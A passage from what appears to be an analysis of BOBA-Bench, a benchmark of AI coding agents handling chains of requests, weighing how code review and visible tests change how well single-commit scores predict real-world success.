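The third objection is that real teams review work between requests. If a team checks each change properly and fixes the problems it finds, the next request starts from working code, much as in a single-commit replay. The average difference of 1 point suggests that single-commit scores are a reasonable guide for that team, at least to whether the next change will work. METR's maintainers rejected many patches that passed the tests, so review also catches problems that BOBA-Bench does not measure. The chain results are more relevant to a team that merges an agent's work without checking it.

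Most teams, even those that don't review changes carefully, keep the tests for each finished change in the project, where the agent can run them, but BOBA-Bench withholds these tests. In a separate experiment on verified code, Cuadron and Gupta let the models see the tests for earlier requests, and success on the next request rose by 4 to 5 points for Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. If a model's failure rate per request fell from 6% to 2%, its chance of completing 20 requests without a failure would rise from 29% to 67%. Some of the gain came from names and conventions that the tests revealed, but an agent in a well-tested project would have that information too.
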